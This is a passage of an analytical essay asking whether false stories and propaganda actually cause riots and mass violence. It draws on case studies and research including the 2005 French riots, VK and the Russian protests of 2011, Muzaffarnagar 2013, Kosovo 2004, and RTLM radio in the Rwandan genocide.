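In the village, the photograph is useful only because everyone sees it together. A football match, the anniversary of a killing or a plain call to meet at eight o'clock might work as well. When people are already willing to commit violence and lack only a time and a place, the violence would probably have happened without the fake (its probability of necessity is low).

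True reports are the most common substitute for fabricated media. In October 2005 two teenagers who were hiding from the police died in an electricity substation near Paris, and riots spread across the suburbs of French cities. *Epidemiological modeling of the 2005 French riots* (2017) describes them as the longest and most widespread in contemporary European history, although they had no leaders and made no political demands. The unrest moved from town to town even though rioters mostly stayed in their own neighbourhoods. The model reproduces this spread with a single trigger, a build-up of social tension and the influence of each place on others, and the trigger does not have to be false.

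A fake is harder to replace when its content does something that a date cannot, such as naming one man or one house, as the accusations behind mob attacks do. It can also lower the threshold for joining in among people who would otherwise think an attack wrong. The experiment in India and Pakistan suggests that, for some causes, people's approval of an attack depends partly on believing the accusation. Posting a fake is also safer than openly calling for an attack, which risks arrest, because the person who posts it can claim to have been warning the neighbours.

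An organiser can produce a fake when it is wanted but can't choose when a true incident happens. Suppose true incidents that would serve equally well occur at random, on average once every four weeks. The chance that none occurs in a given week is e^(−1/4), or about 78%. If a riot follows a fake, the chance that the week would have been peaceful without it is therefore at most 78%. Over 24 weeks, the chance of no such incident is e^(−6), or about 0.25%, so the town would almost certainly have rioted at some point anyway.

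Removing the fake in this example delays the riot by about four weeks on average. The delay may help, because the police can prepare and tempers may cool, so the next true incident may no longer be enough to start a riot. Whether a true incident replaces the fake as a trigger can therefore depend on what people do with the extra time.

### Protest in Russia

The best measurement of how a communication network helps people gather comes from peaceful protests prompted by true news. Russians demonstrated in more than a hundred cities in December 2011 after fraud in a parliamentary election. In *Social Media and Protest Participation*, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020) asked whether VK, the country's most popular social network, had increased the number of protesters.

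Comparing cities with many and few VK users would not show whether VK caused protests, since the same kinds of city might be prone to both social media use and protest. Enikolopov and colleagues instead used the network's early history. Pavel Durov launched VK in October 2006, invited fellow students at St Petersburg State University to join through an online forum, and at first approved each account himself. Those students drew in friends and relatives in their home towns, so cities that happened to send more students to the university in Durov's years got an early start on VK and still had more users in 2011. The researchers used the number of students in Durov's five-year cohort from each of 625 cities as their source of chance variation. They held constant the numbers from the cohorts just before and after to account for any lasting tie between a city and the university.

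"Social Media and Protest Participation: Evidence from Russia" found that 10% more VK users in a city raised the chance of a protest there in the first weekend by 4.6 percentage points, when about 13% of cities had one. It also raised the number of protesters by 19%, though only 0.4% of residents took part in cities that had protests. In a city of average size, 1,000 more users meant roughly 50 more protesters.

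Enikolopov and colleagues tested whether cities with more VK users were already more prone to protest. They looked for the same pattern in protests before VK existed, in 1987–1992, 1997–2002 and 2005, and found no significant effect. They also repeated the first step of the analysis with students from 62 other Russian universities. Only four of these cohorts had a stronger link to VK use than Durov's, and two of the four were in St Petersburg, where students could have heard about the network early.

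Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023) later reported in an *Online Corrigendum* that a coding mistake in the study had given 58 of the 625 cities the wrong coordinates, which distorted two control variables, the straight-line distances to Moscow and St Petersburg. With the correct distances, Durov's cohort no longer predicted VK use, and the main estimates became uninformative. Enikolopov and colleagues attribute this to the two corrected distances being almost perfectly correlated (0.98). The original pattern returns if they keep only one of the two or use driving distances instead, which they prefer. With driving distances, the estimated increase is 4.3 percentage points in the chance of a protest and 18% in the number of protesters.

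The explanation is plausible, although the researchers chose the remedy after seeing the original analysis fail. The direct link between student numbers and protests also held after the correction. But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 11.6 percentage points for the effect of 10% more users.

### Coordination or persuasion

VK might have turned people against the government, or it might have helped existing opponents find one another. If it had worked mainly by persuasion, support for the government should have fallen where VK was popular. But Enikolopov and colleagues' estimates of VK's effect on the government vote are positive in all five national elections they examined, though most are only borderline significant after the correction. A survey taken weeks before the 2011 election also found warmer views of the government in cities with more VK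 use. The original study reported that people in those cities were less ready to protest, but in the corrected analysis that result is no longer distinguishable from zero.

Other tests look for signs of coordination. VK's effect on protest was larger in bigger cities, where gatherings are harder to arrange, while its effect on votes did not grow with city size. Among larger cities with the same total number of users, protests were also less common and smaller where users were divided between VK and Facebook. News of the fraud circulated widely on both networks, so the division should not have kept people from hearing about it, but it would have made planning together harder. In about two thirds of the cities with protests, people had set up VK groups to organise them.

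The data also resemble Granovetter's model. VK use was strongly related to protest in cities where more than roughly a quarter of the population used it, but there was no clear relationship in cities below that level. This comparison does not use the student cohorts, so it may partly reflect other differences between the cities.

Videos of ballot stuffing spread on social media on election day, after the survey, and may have changed minds within hours. Enikolopov and colleagues accept this possibility, but reply that the protesters' demands went beyond the election and that VK's estimated effect on the government vote was still positive in 2016. Their reply is reasonable but not conclusive, because a person can be outraged for a fortnight and still vote for the ruling party five years later. The way users were split between VK and Facebook provides better evidence, which comes from comparing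 cities where similar numbers of people could have seen the same news.

Marching in a square requires less of people than attacking a shop, and police can also read a public page that directs rioters. In a later summary, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023) caution that the 2011 protests took the government by surprise, so the result may not hold where officials are ready to censor or manipulate such networks. They also note that easier coordination may increase extremism and hate crime. The original study measures the effect of a large user base built up over five years, so it can't show what any one message did.

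### The English riots of 2011

People used messages to gather for violence during the riots in England in August 2011. Police shot dead Mark Duggan in Tottenham, north London, and two days later a protest there turned into a riot, which spread across London and then to other cities. Politicians quickly blamed social media, and the prime minister, David Cameron, said the government was considering whether to stop people using it to plot violence.

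Rob Procter, Farida Vis and Alex Voss studied 2.6 million tweets about the riots and found little sign that people used Twitter to organise them. Users passed on news and arranged to clean up the streets. Some spread false rumours, including one that tigers had escaped from London Zoo, and others challenged the rumours. Because the tweets came from riot-related hashtags, the sample may miss people planning to loot, who had little reason to label their messages. Interviews with rioters by the *Guardian* and the London School of Economics suggested that they had organised through BlackBerry Messenger instead, a free service that let people message all their contacts at once, out of public view.

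This fits the joining game if friends' contact lists overlapped. Someone who received a message with a time and a shopping street could assume that many of his friends had it too, while the police could not easily read it. Such a message could work without a false story. The shooting was real, and later looters could see from the previous night's television that others were getting away with it.

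### The Great Fear of 1789

During the Great Fear of 1789, in the weeks after the fall of the Bastille, people across France heard that gangs of brigands paid by nobles were coming to destroy their crops. None of it was true, according to OncoLab's *Epidemiology models explain rumour spreading during France’s Great Fear of 1789*, a summary from the laboratory of two of the researchers who studied the episode. Between 20 July and 6 August, peasants nevertheless mobilised across much of the country, and in some regions they attacked their lords' châteaux.

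Stefano Zapperi and colleagues published a model of the Great Fear of 1789 in *Nature* in 2025. They took dates and places from records that the historian Georges Lefebvre had compiled almost a century earlier, mapped them onto the roads of the time, and treated the rumour as an infection that passes from town to town. ZME Science lists separate waves starting in Clisson on 20 July, Nogent-le-Bernard on 21 July and Vesoul on 22 July. According to Popular Science's *Rumors spread like viruses. The French Revolution proved it*, the rumour travelled about 28 miles (45 km) a day, some 40% of the affected places were near a postal station, and the spread peaked on 30 July.

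Historians have long disagreed about whether the panic was an outburst of emotion or a reasoned revolt. In *Epidémiologie de la Grande Peur* (2025), Parent and Bastidon, who co-wrote the study, say they think the model settles the question in favour of a reasoned revolt. The rumour spread most in densely populated and more literate towns, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that ignorant peasants in remote places believed anything they heard. However, literate towns near post roads may also have left more letters for Lefebvre to find, so some of the pattern could reflect which records survived.

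Parent and Bastidon find that peasants mainly attacked châteaux in regions where the law required a lord to produce written title to his land, so burning the papers could end his claim and the dues that went with it. Where the burden of proof lay with the peasant, a written renunciation from the lord was enough, and in Brittany destroying the papers would have achieved nothing. A villager who feared only brigands had no reason to burn a land register. In the regions where attacks were concentrated, the false story seems to have brought people together, and an older grievance then determined what they did. This is close to a coordinating role, though the part of the rumour that blamed the nobles may also have helped to justify the attacks.

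The violence was also limited. Popular Science reports that in most cases the rioters only left letters declaring the end of feudal privileges, and that fewer than twenty people are thought to have died.

Parent and Bastidon also argue that the rumour died out because it had served its purpose, since it faded two days after the National Assembly abolished feudal privileges on the night of 4 August. This timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because the spread had already peaked on 30 July. At the rumour's speed, news from Versailles would have travelled only about 90 km in two days, far short of the last outbreaks in Brittany and the Pyrenees. A rumour can also fade because it has run out of new towns to reach.

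The model is designed to explain where the rumour spread, so it does not estimate how many châteaux would have burned in the summer of 1789 without the rumour. Bread was expensive, villagers owed feudal dues and the Bastille had just fallen, so true news could have given them a reason to gather. But news of a real event in Paris might not have persuaded as many people to take up arms in the same fortnight as a rumour of brigands in the next valley could.

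## Organisers, politicians and police

Scholars of ethnic riots disagree about why only some angry crowds turn violent, and therefore about how much a false story matters. Horowitz puts most weight on what ordinary rioters believe. The political scientists Paul Brass and Steven Wilkinson emphasise other actors: Brass the organisers who prepare riots, and Wilkinson the governments that command the police.

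### Why rumours come just before the killing

Horowitz observes in *Group Loyalty and Ethnic Violence* that rumours of aggression are very often the last event before a deadly riot starts. Many accuse the target group of poisoning the water or mutilating women. As they spread, rumours exaggerate an injury in a fight into a death, and one death into many. These rumours are almost always false, but people who believe them see an attack as self-defence, because they think they will die unless they strike first.

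Horowitz thinks it is more important to ask why so many people believed a rumour than to ask who started it and why, as many analysts do. Most of the killers are ordinary working men, and their neighbours usually approve afterwards. Horowitz argues that if people were unwilling to kill, the manipulators would have to look for other opportunities.

On this account, a hostile crowd may need some story of threat, but the same few accusations recur in dozens of countries, which suggests that it can easily find another. Horowitz adds that the incident must seem to threaten the whole group, so a fake about a private quarrel would probably not trigger violence.

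Rioters also look for signs that the authorities will allow violence. In Tuva, then part of the Soviet Union, hostility to Russians turned violent in 1990, but the police made clear that they would not tolerate riots. People who wanted to attack Russians committed individual murders instead. Horowitz told the United States Institute of Peace that he knew of no deadly ethnic riot in which more rioters died than targets. He concludes that rioters usually judge the risks accurately and that the police can deter them by raising those risks.

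### Specialists who choose the incident

Brass, who studied riots in northern India for nearly four decades, argues in *On the Study of Riots, Pogroms, and Genocide* (2002) that towns where riots recur have "institutionalized riot systems", in which people play particular roles. "Fire tenders" keep tension alive with inflammatory acts. "Conversion specialists" address the crowd and signal when violence should begin. Criminals and very poor people do much of the fighting in return for rewards, and politicians and local newspapers then blame the violence on the anger of the masses.

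Minor incidents between Hindus and Muslims are common, and most do not lead to riots. In Brass's account, riot specialists inflate one when a riot would be useful, often before an election. In *Politics by other means*, a review of Brass's book on the city of Aligarh, Hansen (2006) notes that riots there have repeatedly broken out in only four or five localities, all home to experienced riot specialists.

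A riot in Meerut in October 1961 shows that such a system may have little need for a false story. Brass's account, in *Development of an Institutionalised Riot System in Meerut City, 1961 to 1982*, relies mainly on a Muslim lawyer who saw part of the riot. Muslim students in Aligarh had beaten a Hindu student, Iqbal Singh, who then came to Meerut and led 100 to 150 people towards a Muslim college. The city magistrate and a senior police officer walked with them. When bystanders objected to the vandalism, the officials replied that a show of force would cause a bigger riot.

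The next day a procession of about 1,000 people set out for Muslim shops, and Muslim residents came out with sticks and short spears to block it. The police charged the Muslims, and the Hindu crowd began burning and killing. Fourteen people died in the riots. The beating had really happened, and the Muslims who came out to fight had been correctly told that a hostile procession was coming.

The lawyer gave his account 22 years later, and it conflicts with a newspaper report that Singh was in custody in Aligarh. The theory also has a more general weakness. Hansen asks why riots occur in places without a riot system, and suggests that the theory comes close to a tautology if the answer is that a first riot is a step towards building one. Brass accepts that frequent riots do not prove that such a system exists, and thinks only fieldwork can do so. In the same set of reviews, Roger Petersen asks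 why the public keeps turning up for these organised riots, and suggests that many participants know exactly what they are doing and want to do it.

That is nearer to Horowitz's view. His publisher, the University of California Press, says deliberate organisation has a "surprisingly limited role" in his findings. Horowitz and Brass therefore disagree about who drives a riot, but both treat the individual story as replaceable, Horowitz because the crowd wants one and Brass because a specialist can supply one. Brass also agrees that the authorities can stop riots. In his reply to the reviewers, he says that a competent district magistrate and police chief, backed by the state government, can prevent or quickly end any riot of the type common in northern and western India.

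### Governments that stop riots or let them run

State governments in India control the police, and Wilkinson (2004), in *The Electoral Incentives for Ethnic Violence*, examines when they choose to use them. He argues that politicians often plan riots to make voters think of themselves as members of an ethnic or religious group. An upper-caste Hindu party, for example, may struggle to win poorer Hindus with economic promises, but can gain their votes if a riot makes religion the main issue. One way to provoke a riot is to send a religious procession through a Muslim neighbourhood.

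A government that needs Muslim votes has the opposite incentive. When many parties compete, each is more likely to need Muslim support, now or in a later coalition. In *Votes and Violence* (2004), which sets out the full theory, Wilkinson cites Bihar and Kerala as Indian states where this need leads governments to protect minorities.

He tested the idea by comparing the number of Hindu–Muslim riots, and of deaths in them, with the effective number of parties in each state, a measure that gives more weight to larger parties. The usual formula is 1 / Σs², where s is each party's share of the vote. Two equal parties count as 2, and parties with 60%, 30% and 10% of the vote count as about 2.2. Wikisum's *Wilkinson*, a set of anonymous student notes whose host does not vouch for their accuracy, records that violence falls as the effective number of parties rises.

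In the spring of 2002, militants tried to foment violence in many Indian states, but large riots took place in Gujarat, according to the bookseller Angus & Robertson's description of the book. According to the student notes, Gujarat was the only state whose party system gave the government no reason to protect Muslims, and the only one that allowed the violence. If so, provocation was not enough without a permissive government, though one state is a small basis for a rule. Reverse causation is also possible, according to the notes, since riots may push voters into fewer and larger parties.

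Jha (2013), in *Unfinished Business*, compared towns within Gujarat, so differences between states cannot explain the results. Towns with close votes in the preceding state election had more riots in 2002. The effect was smaller in medieval port towns, and Jha links this to a history of Hindus and Muslims depending on each other economically.

Local ties may therefore weaken an electoral incentive. Varshney makes the stronger claim that trade unions and other associations with both Hindu and Muslim members can stop rumours before they lead to violence. Ahmedabad had many such associations in 1947 and escaped the riots that accompanied India's partition. By 1969 they had weakened, and a rumour that a Muslim had killed a cow preceded five days of rioting and 633 deaths. Brass thinks such ties cannot withstand a political movement that wants violence. In Meerut in 1961, Muslim politicians set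 out to reason with Hindu acquaintances in the procession, but the riot still happened.

### Muzaffarnagar, 2013

On 27 August 2013, three men died in violence in Kawal, a village in the Muzaffarnagar district of Uttar Pradesh. Shahnawaz was a Muslim, and Sachin and Gaurav were Hindus from the Jat farming caste. In the popular account, Shahnawaz had harassed a Jat girl, her brothers killed him, and Muslim villagers lynched them in revenge. But according to New Age Islam, the family's complaint to the police did not mention harassment.

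The state government promptly transferred the district magistrate and the police chief, and the authorities released 14 people arrested over the killings. According to India TV, a later inquiry found that the transfers had caused resentment among Jats and that the releases suggested the government was favouring one community. Firstpost's *Intelligence failure led to the 2013 Muzaffarnagar riots finds judicial panel* reports that on 30 August politicians addressed a crowd at a road junction in language the inquiry called objectionable.

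A recycled video that supposedly showed the lynching of Sachin and Gaurav then spread on YouTube and WhatsApp. The regional police chief found that it dated from August 2012 and judged from the language that it came from western Pakistan, though some reports place it in Afghanistan. He ordered its deletion and named Sangeet Som, a state legislator from the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), as one of two people who had uploaded it, but NDTV reports only an allegation that Som "liked" the video.

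Ten days after the killings, Hindus held a mass meeting, and mobs then burned Muslim homes and killed some of the residents. About 60 people died in the riots, and thousands lost their homes.

Justice Vishnu Sahai spent two years on the official inquiry and examined 478 witnesses, 101 of them police and administrative officials (Rediff, 2015). He called the false video "one of the potent reasons" for the riots (quoted in Rediff), but he also called resentment over the transfers "a major reason" (quoted in India Legal). He listed the speeches, the releases and exaggerated press reports among the other causes, and held the new police chief and a local intelligence inspector directly responsible.

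A list of causes does not show which of them were necessary for the riot, and there are reasons to doubt how the inquiry assigned blame. It cleared the state government, and in *Muzaffarnagar riots* (2016) Newslaundry asks why it did not question BJP politicians. The Deccan Herald called the report "disappointingly evasive" about the causes and the perpetrators.

The video's central claim, that Muslims had killed two Jats in Kawal, was true. Seeing footage of a brutal killing may have brought more people to the meeting or made them angrier. But the killings in Kawal, the speeches and the resentment did not depend on the video. A riot of some kind would therefore probably have happened without it, though some of the riot deaths might not have.

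The case also does not fully fit Wilkinson's theory. The governing Samajwadi Party relied heavily on Muslim votes, so it had good reason to protect Muslims. If the inquiry was right that local officers misjudged the danger, a government can fail to stop a riot even when it has an electoral incentive to do so.

### Kosovo, March 2004

In 2004 the United Nations administered Kosovo, which had an ethnic Albanian majority and a Serb minority. On 16 March about 18,000 Albanians protested across the territory against the arrest of former guerrillas on war crimes charges. The speeches were hostile, but the protests ended peacefully. Meanwhile, Serbs were blocking two main roads because someone had shot and wounded a young Serb.

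At about four that afternoon, four Albanian boys went into the river Ibar near the village of Caber, and only one survived. The public broadcaster, RTK, heard about the incident from callers between 18:30 and 19:00. A police spokeswoman, Tracy Becker, asked it not to mention Serbs because nobody had confirmed their involvement, but from about 20:30 RTK's on-screen text described the boys as victims of a Serb attack. The survivor told RTK that Serbs with a dog had sworn at the boys from a house, but he did not say that Serbs had chased them. Two hours later he told another channel that the boys had feared the dog and that the Serbs were too far away to hurt them.

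*The Role of the Media in the March 2004 Events in Kosovo* (Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, 2004) found that in one late bulletin the broadcaster RTK gave 258 seconds to material supporting the story of an ethnic attack and 12 seconds to Becker.

The next morning teachers led about 1,000 schoolchildren on a march in the divided city of Mitrovica. Around 100 young men followed them. When the children left the bridge area, the men charged across the bridge towards the Serb side and fighting began. Between 50,000 and 60,000 people took to the streets across Kosovo that day. Over three days 19 people died, 11 Albanians and eight Serbs, and rioters burned or looted several hundred homes.

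Miklós Haraszti, the OSCE's representative on media freedom, concluded that without the reckless reporting the violence might have been less intense or "might not have taken place at all". His main evidence is the difference between the two days, a useful comparison because long-standing grievances could hardly have changed overnight. But three boys had also gone missing in that time, and RTK's callers suspected Serbs before it broadcast anything. Even a careful report of the drownings might have brought out more than 18,000 people, so the difference between the two days overstates the effect of the false part of the story.

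Robert Gillette, the Temporary Media Commissioner, was more cautious in a separate inquiry for the OSCE. He thought a search for clear cause and effect was unlikely to be fruitful, partly because mobile phones had also helped spread the protests. He saw signs of organisation in Mitrovica and in some attacks on Serb homes, and wrote that calm and accurate journalism might have denied organised groups a pretext. The International Federation of Journalists rejected Haraszti's report. Aidan White, the federation's general secretary, said the report looked like politicians "letting themselves off the hook", according to IFEX's *IFJ says report lets politicians off the hook by blaming media*.

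The broadcasts probably mattered more than the video did in Muzaffarnagar. Each of the three main channels reached about 70% of the population, so viewers could assume that others had heard the same accusation. Some school directors who heard it ordered their pupils to join the protests. The accusation also presented an apparent accident as a crime by Serbs, whereas the video illustrated a killing that people already knew about. On this evidence, the false story had at least a strong coordinating role and may have instigated many of those who joined on 17 March. Television alone less easily explains the men who shadowed the children.

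International troop reinforcements had arrived by 19 March, and the violence subsided. Officials had feared new riots at the boys' funerals on 21 March, but large crowds attended and the day remained peaceful. Many people may have been exhausted or shocked by then, but the anger over the drownings did not have to disappear for the violence to stop.

### An open call to destroy a newspaper

On 18 December, almost certainly in 2025, the New York-based activist Elias Hossain urged his 2.2 million Facebook followers not to leave a single brick of Prothom Alo, one of Bangladesh's largest newspapers. A mob attacked its Dhaka office within hours. BOOM's *Livestream To Mob Violence* gives the year as 2024, but the newsletter dates from early 2026 and presents the attack as part of a campaign that had lasted more than a year.

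Hossain's post named a target. It did not need to claim that anything had happened, because the mob had a real event to react to. News had just arrived that Sharif Osman Hadi, a young activist shot in Dhaka days earlier, had died. Removing every fabricated picture that day would not have removed Hossain's instruction. BOOM also describes how Hossain's collaborator in Paris, Pinaki Bhattacharya, had spent over a year portraying the country's leading media houses as enemies of the people.

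BOOM presents the post as enough to send the mob, but the sequence of events cannot establish that, because people angry about Hadi's death might have gone to the newspaper anyway. The case does show that an organiser with a large following and a prepared audience can call for an attack without inventing a reason for it.

### Would removing the stories prevent any riots?

Organisers keep using false stories, which suggests they find them useful. The tactic can also be risky, as police arrested Som over his alleged part in spreading the video. If a story makes a crowd larger or an attack easier to start, removing it should prevent some violence, even where organisers had planned a riot.

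The argument is sound but incomplete, because a story can be useful to an organiser without affecting the crowd. In Brass's account, organisers and politicians also need an explanation afterwards that shifts the blame elsewhere. A false atrocity story can do this even if every rioter would have come without it. Organisers may also overestimate the effect of their own propaganda.

How much violence the authorities prevent by removing false stories depends largely on what organisers do next. Suppose organisers try to start a riot in 100 towns and succeed in 30 with a false story, but would succeed in only 15 with no story at all. Removing the false stories would prevent 15 riots if organisers had nothing to replace them with. If they found an equally effective substitute in two thirds of those 15 towns, removal would prevent only five. Police who stopped two thirds of the original 30 riots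 would prevent 20.

These figures are invented, and the share of towns with a substitute could be much lower. But a network that can choose from years of real quarrels will rarely lack material. The two measures also complement each other, because a smaller crowd is easier to police.

Corrections also depend on people willing to pass them on. At about ten o'clock on the night before the Kosovo riots, Becker gave RTK and another channel an on-camera interview, asking people to stay at home and repeating that there was no evidence that Serbs had killed the children. As far as Haraszti's researcher could establish, RTK never broadcast her appeal.

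## Radio and film: measured effects of propaganda

In Rwanda in 1994 the government itself organised the killing, and a popular radio station urged listeners to join in. Hills blocked the station's signal in some villages but not others, and the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott used this difference to estimate how many people became killers because of the broadcasts. Other researchers have used similar methods to study a racist film in the United States, Nazi radio in Germany and Serbian radio in Croatia. The studies of Rwanda and the film are the strongest causal evidence that media content can raise violence, because they measure actual killings and riots.

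### A station that some villages could not hear

Most Rwandans were Hutu, and about a tenth were Tutsi. A Tutsi-led rebel army had been at war with the Hutu-dominated government since 1990. On 6 April 1994 someone shot down the plane carrying the president, Juvénal Habyarimana. Hutu extremists took over the government within days and began a campaign to kill Tutsis across the country. At least 500,000 people died before the rebels won in July.

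Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) went on air in July 1993. Its founders belonged to Hutu Power, the movement that seized the government after the assassination. RTLM offered pop music, gossip and phone-in shows, and soon became the country's most popular station. It also called Tutsis cockroaches, accused Tutsi civilians of plotting with the rebels and described killing them as self-defence. Once the genocide began, it told listeners that the authorities wanted the killing and would not punish it, and that Hutus who refused to help were accomplices of the enemy.

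RTLM's founders probably put their transmitters where they expected the most willing listeners, so simply comparing places with and without reception could mislead. The main transmitter stood on Mount Muhe in the north-west, the political base of leading Hutu Power politicians, and a smaller one stood in the capital, Kigali. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) therefore compared villages within the same commune, a unit of local government. He used engineering software and a digital terrain map to predict the signal in every 90-metre square, and from this calculated the share of each village that could receive RTLM.

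Yanagizawa-Drott then controlled for each village's distance from the transmitter, its altitude and how much the altitude varied. The remaining variation in radio reception depended mainly on whether a hilltop happened to stand between the transmitter and the village. It was not significantly related to any of the village characteristics he checked.

Yanagizawa-Drott counted participants using prosecutions in the *gacaca* courts, local courts that Rwanda set up to try genocide suspects. About 77,000 people faced charges as organisers or members of armed groups, which at village level mostly meant the militias. About 432,000 others faced charges as ordinary citizens. *Propaganda and Conflict* calls the first category militia violence and the second individual violence, although most killers in both acted in groups.

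Across 1,065 villages, full reception raised the number of people prosecuted by 62–69% compared with no reception. Few villages had full reception, so a more typical comparison is an increase of one standard deviation in coverage, about 23 percentage points, which was associated with 12–13% more participants.

The probability of necessity is the share of participants who would not have taken part without the radio station RTLM. In a fully covered village, that share was roughly 40%, assuming that the hills made reception effectively random and that RTLM deterred nobody. The national share is much smaller because RTLM reached only about a fifth of the average village.

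Yanagizawa-Drott also ran a placebo test with Radio Rwanda, the state station. It had carried some anti-Tutsi propaganda, but this was far less extreme than RTLM's, and internal power struggles left the station largely inactive in the first weeks of the genocide. Reception of Radio Rwanda had no significant effect on prosecutions, and including it barely changed the estimate for RTLM. Access to a radio signal therefore does not explain the result. The test also makes it less likely that later government broadcasts on Radio Rwanda distorted the prosecution figures by encouraging witnesses to come forward.

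Prosecutions could still understate RTLM's effect, because fewer Tutsis survived to testify in places where the killing was worst. As a check, Yanagizawa-Drott used a survey from 1999 and 2000 in which women in about 2,400 households reported how many of their children had died. More had died where RTLM reception was better. The pattern appeared only among households that had lived in the village during the genocide, and mainly among sons, which is consistent with the killers targeting males more often.

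### Militias and the villages next door

About 509,000 people were prosecuted, and by this estimate RTLM caused about 51,000 of them, or 10%, to take part. The station accounts for 29% of militia violence but only 6.5% of individual violence. Of the 22,000 extra militia participants, about 6,000 joined because of reception in their own village and the other 16,000 because of reception in villages within 10 kilometres.

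A listener within 10 kilometres of a village had about a fifth as much effect on collective violence there as a listener in the village itself. But the average village had 4,850 inhabitants and about 96,600 people living within 10 kilometres, so nearby listeners had a larger combined effect than those in the village. Yanagizawa-Drott found no effect from reception further away, and no spillover in individual violence.

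The difference between militias and ordinary citizens suggests that the broadcasts worked partly through coordination. If neighbours had just spread RTLM's message by word of mouth to areas without reception, individual violence should have risen there too. A militia attack needs many participants, so men roused by the radio could make an attack feasible for others who had not heard the broadcasts. In interviews by the journalist Jean Hatzfeld, killers described militiamen arriving by vehicle from the surrounding areas to lead larger operations and pressing the locals to work harder.

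Militia violence did not rise with radio reception where few people in a village could listen, but it rose sharply once much of the village could. The threshold model of crowds predicts this kind of jump, but the confidence intervals are wide, so the shape of the curve is weak evidence for the model.

The spillover estimate is 2.04 on the study's scale, but its 95% confidence interval goes down to 0.53, so the true effect could be about a quarter as strong. Errors in the map of a village's own reception could also look like an effect of its neighbours' reception, but Yanagizawa-Drott calculated that such errors would produce an estimate of only about 0.16, too small to explain the result.

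Gordon Danning, who worked for an American free-speech organisation, points out in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (2018) that the *gacaca* courts tried people where the crime took place, not where the suspect lived. Some of the extra militiamen counted in a village without reception may therefore have come from a covered village to kill. In that case, RTLM would still have caused violence beyond its range, but it would have recruited fewer people there.

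Yanagizawa-Drott emphasised coordination more in the 2012 working paper of *Propaganda and Conflict* than in the published version. The working paper began with a model in which mass media help people act together. It reported that RTLM had a larger effect on violence that needed more coordination, and concluded that media can work partly as "a coordination device". The published version kept the estimate of 51,000 but moved the model to an online appendix. It reported that the direct effects on militia and individual violence were too close to tell apart statistically, and left open whether the spillovers came from joint action or from information passing between neighbours.

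The number of deaths is much less certain than the number of participants. Yanagizawa-Drott's figure of about 50,000 deaths assumes that deaths were proportional to prosecutions, which he calls speculative. An earlier draft, whose abstract appears in Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011), gave at least 45,000, based on a slightly lower estimate of the station's share.

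All these figures also assume that nobody would have made up for the station's absence. Yanagizawa-Drott acknowledges that politicians might have responded to a shutdown by other means. Hutu Power controlled the army, the militias and much of the local administration, so some of the 51,000 would probably have received the same message in person.

### Did reception mean listening?

Danning mainly objects that the study measures who could receive RTLM at home, not who heard it. Research in Zambia and Kenya found that men carried radios into the fields and that people listened together in markets and bars. Rwandans also listened in bars and taxis, and many farmed slopes where the signal was better than in the valleys. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then climbed down and told people what he had heard.

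If Danning is right about listening habits, villages with and without reception would have differed less in what they heard. This should have reduced the difference in violence between them, yet Yanagizawa-Drott still found one, so the effect of hearing RTLM may have been larger than the published estimate.

Errors that were correlated with violence would be more serious. Danning suggests that a government resettlement programme may have introduced some, because rural families who moved chose between hillsides and valley bottoms, and the terrain may have affected both their choice and the software's mistakes. This is possible, but Danning does not show that any such errors were correlated with the killing.

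Danning also notes that 34% of households owned a radio, although according to the study only about 20% of the population had RTLM reception. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since people without RTLM reception could listen to Radio Rwanda or foreign stations.

A later study gives some support to using radio reception as a measure of listening. After the genocide, the new government used Radio Rwanda to promote a shared national identity. Blouin and Mukand (2019), in *Erasing Ethnicity?*, tested 438 people in 52 villages, again relying on hills that blocked the signal. People in villages with reception were 15.6 percentage points more likely to choose someone of the other ethnicity as a partner for a joint task. In a trust game played in private, they offered 47% more to players of the other ethnicity. These differences would be hard to explain if reception had little to do with listening,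 though listening habits may have changed since 1994.

Danning then tested whether RTLM reception helps predict violence. He fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to three quarters of the villages and used it to predict participation in the rest. The model correctly identified which of two villages had more participants 64.4% of the time with RTLM reception included and 64.5% of the time without it. Danning argues that a real cause should improve prediction.

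However, the test is not very sensitive. Villages differed for many reasons that the model cannot capture, so a typical effect of 12–13% would rarely change which of two villages ranked higher. Danning also tested only a village's own reception, but most of the effect on militias came from reception in surrounding villages.

He cites another null result by the sociologist Nyseth Brehm, who analysed whole communes and found no significant link between RTLM coverage and killing. But Yanagizawa-Drott's method relies on differences between villages in the same commune. Comparing whole communes loses those differences, so where the founders put the transmitters can again distort the results. Reception was better in the north, for example, where fewer Tutsis lived and the rebels were advancing.

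Danning accepts that the broadcasts probably had some effect, because RTLM sometimes told killers where to find particular people. The criticism is therefore mainly a reason to distrust the precision of the 10% estimate.

### The killers' own accounts

In 2002 the political scientist Scott Straus surveyed 210 perpetrators who had confessed and been sentenced, chosen at random in 15 Rwandan prisons. He reports in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* that, when asked whether radio had led them to take part in the attacks, about 85% of the 176 who answered said it had not. Nobody named it as the most important reason. Most said that an official, a local notable or a group of violent men had recruited them face to face.

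Straus also found that most of the killing happened before the second week of May, whereas most of the extreme broadcasts on record came later. The record is limited, though, because only four of the 34 transcripts Straus analysed date from the first month of the genocide and 11 have no date.

He then compared the dates when killing began in different regions with four guesses at RTLM's range, and none fitted well. The range was uncertain because a technician had told the international tribunal for Rwanda that the Mount Muhe transmitter was weaker than the 100-watt one in Kigali, while the government data Yanagizawa-Drott used put it at 1,000 watts. That difference would greatly change which areas could listen.

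The survey and the radio estimate do not necessarily contradict each other. A man whose neighbour recruited him could truthfully say that radio did not lead him to kill, even if RTLM had incited the neighbour. The spillover estimate is designed to include such people. Some of Straus's respondents also said that the broadcasts were meant for the authorities. If they were right, RTLM was a way for leaders to coordinate with one another.

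The 15% who did say radio had led them to take part tended to have committed more violence and were more likely to have been leaders. Radio may have made them more violent, or violent men may have been more attracted to RTLM. Straus concludes that the station's effects were marginal but real. In a later version, *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), he says that RTLM emboldened hardliners and reinforced in-person recruitment.

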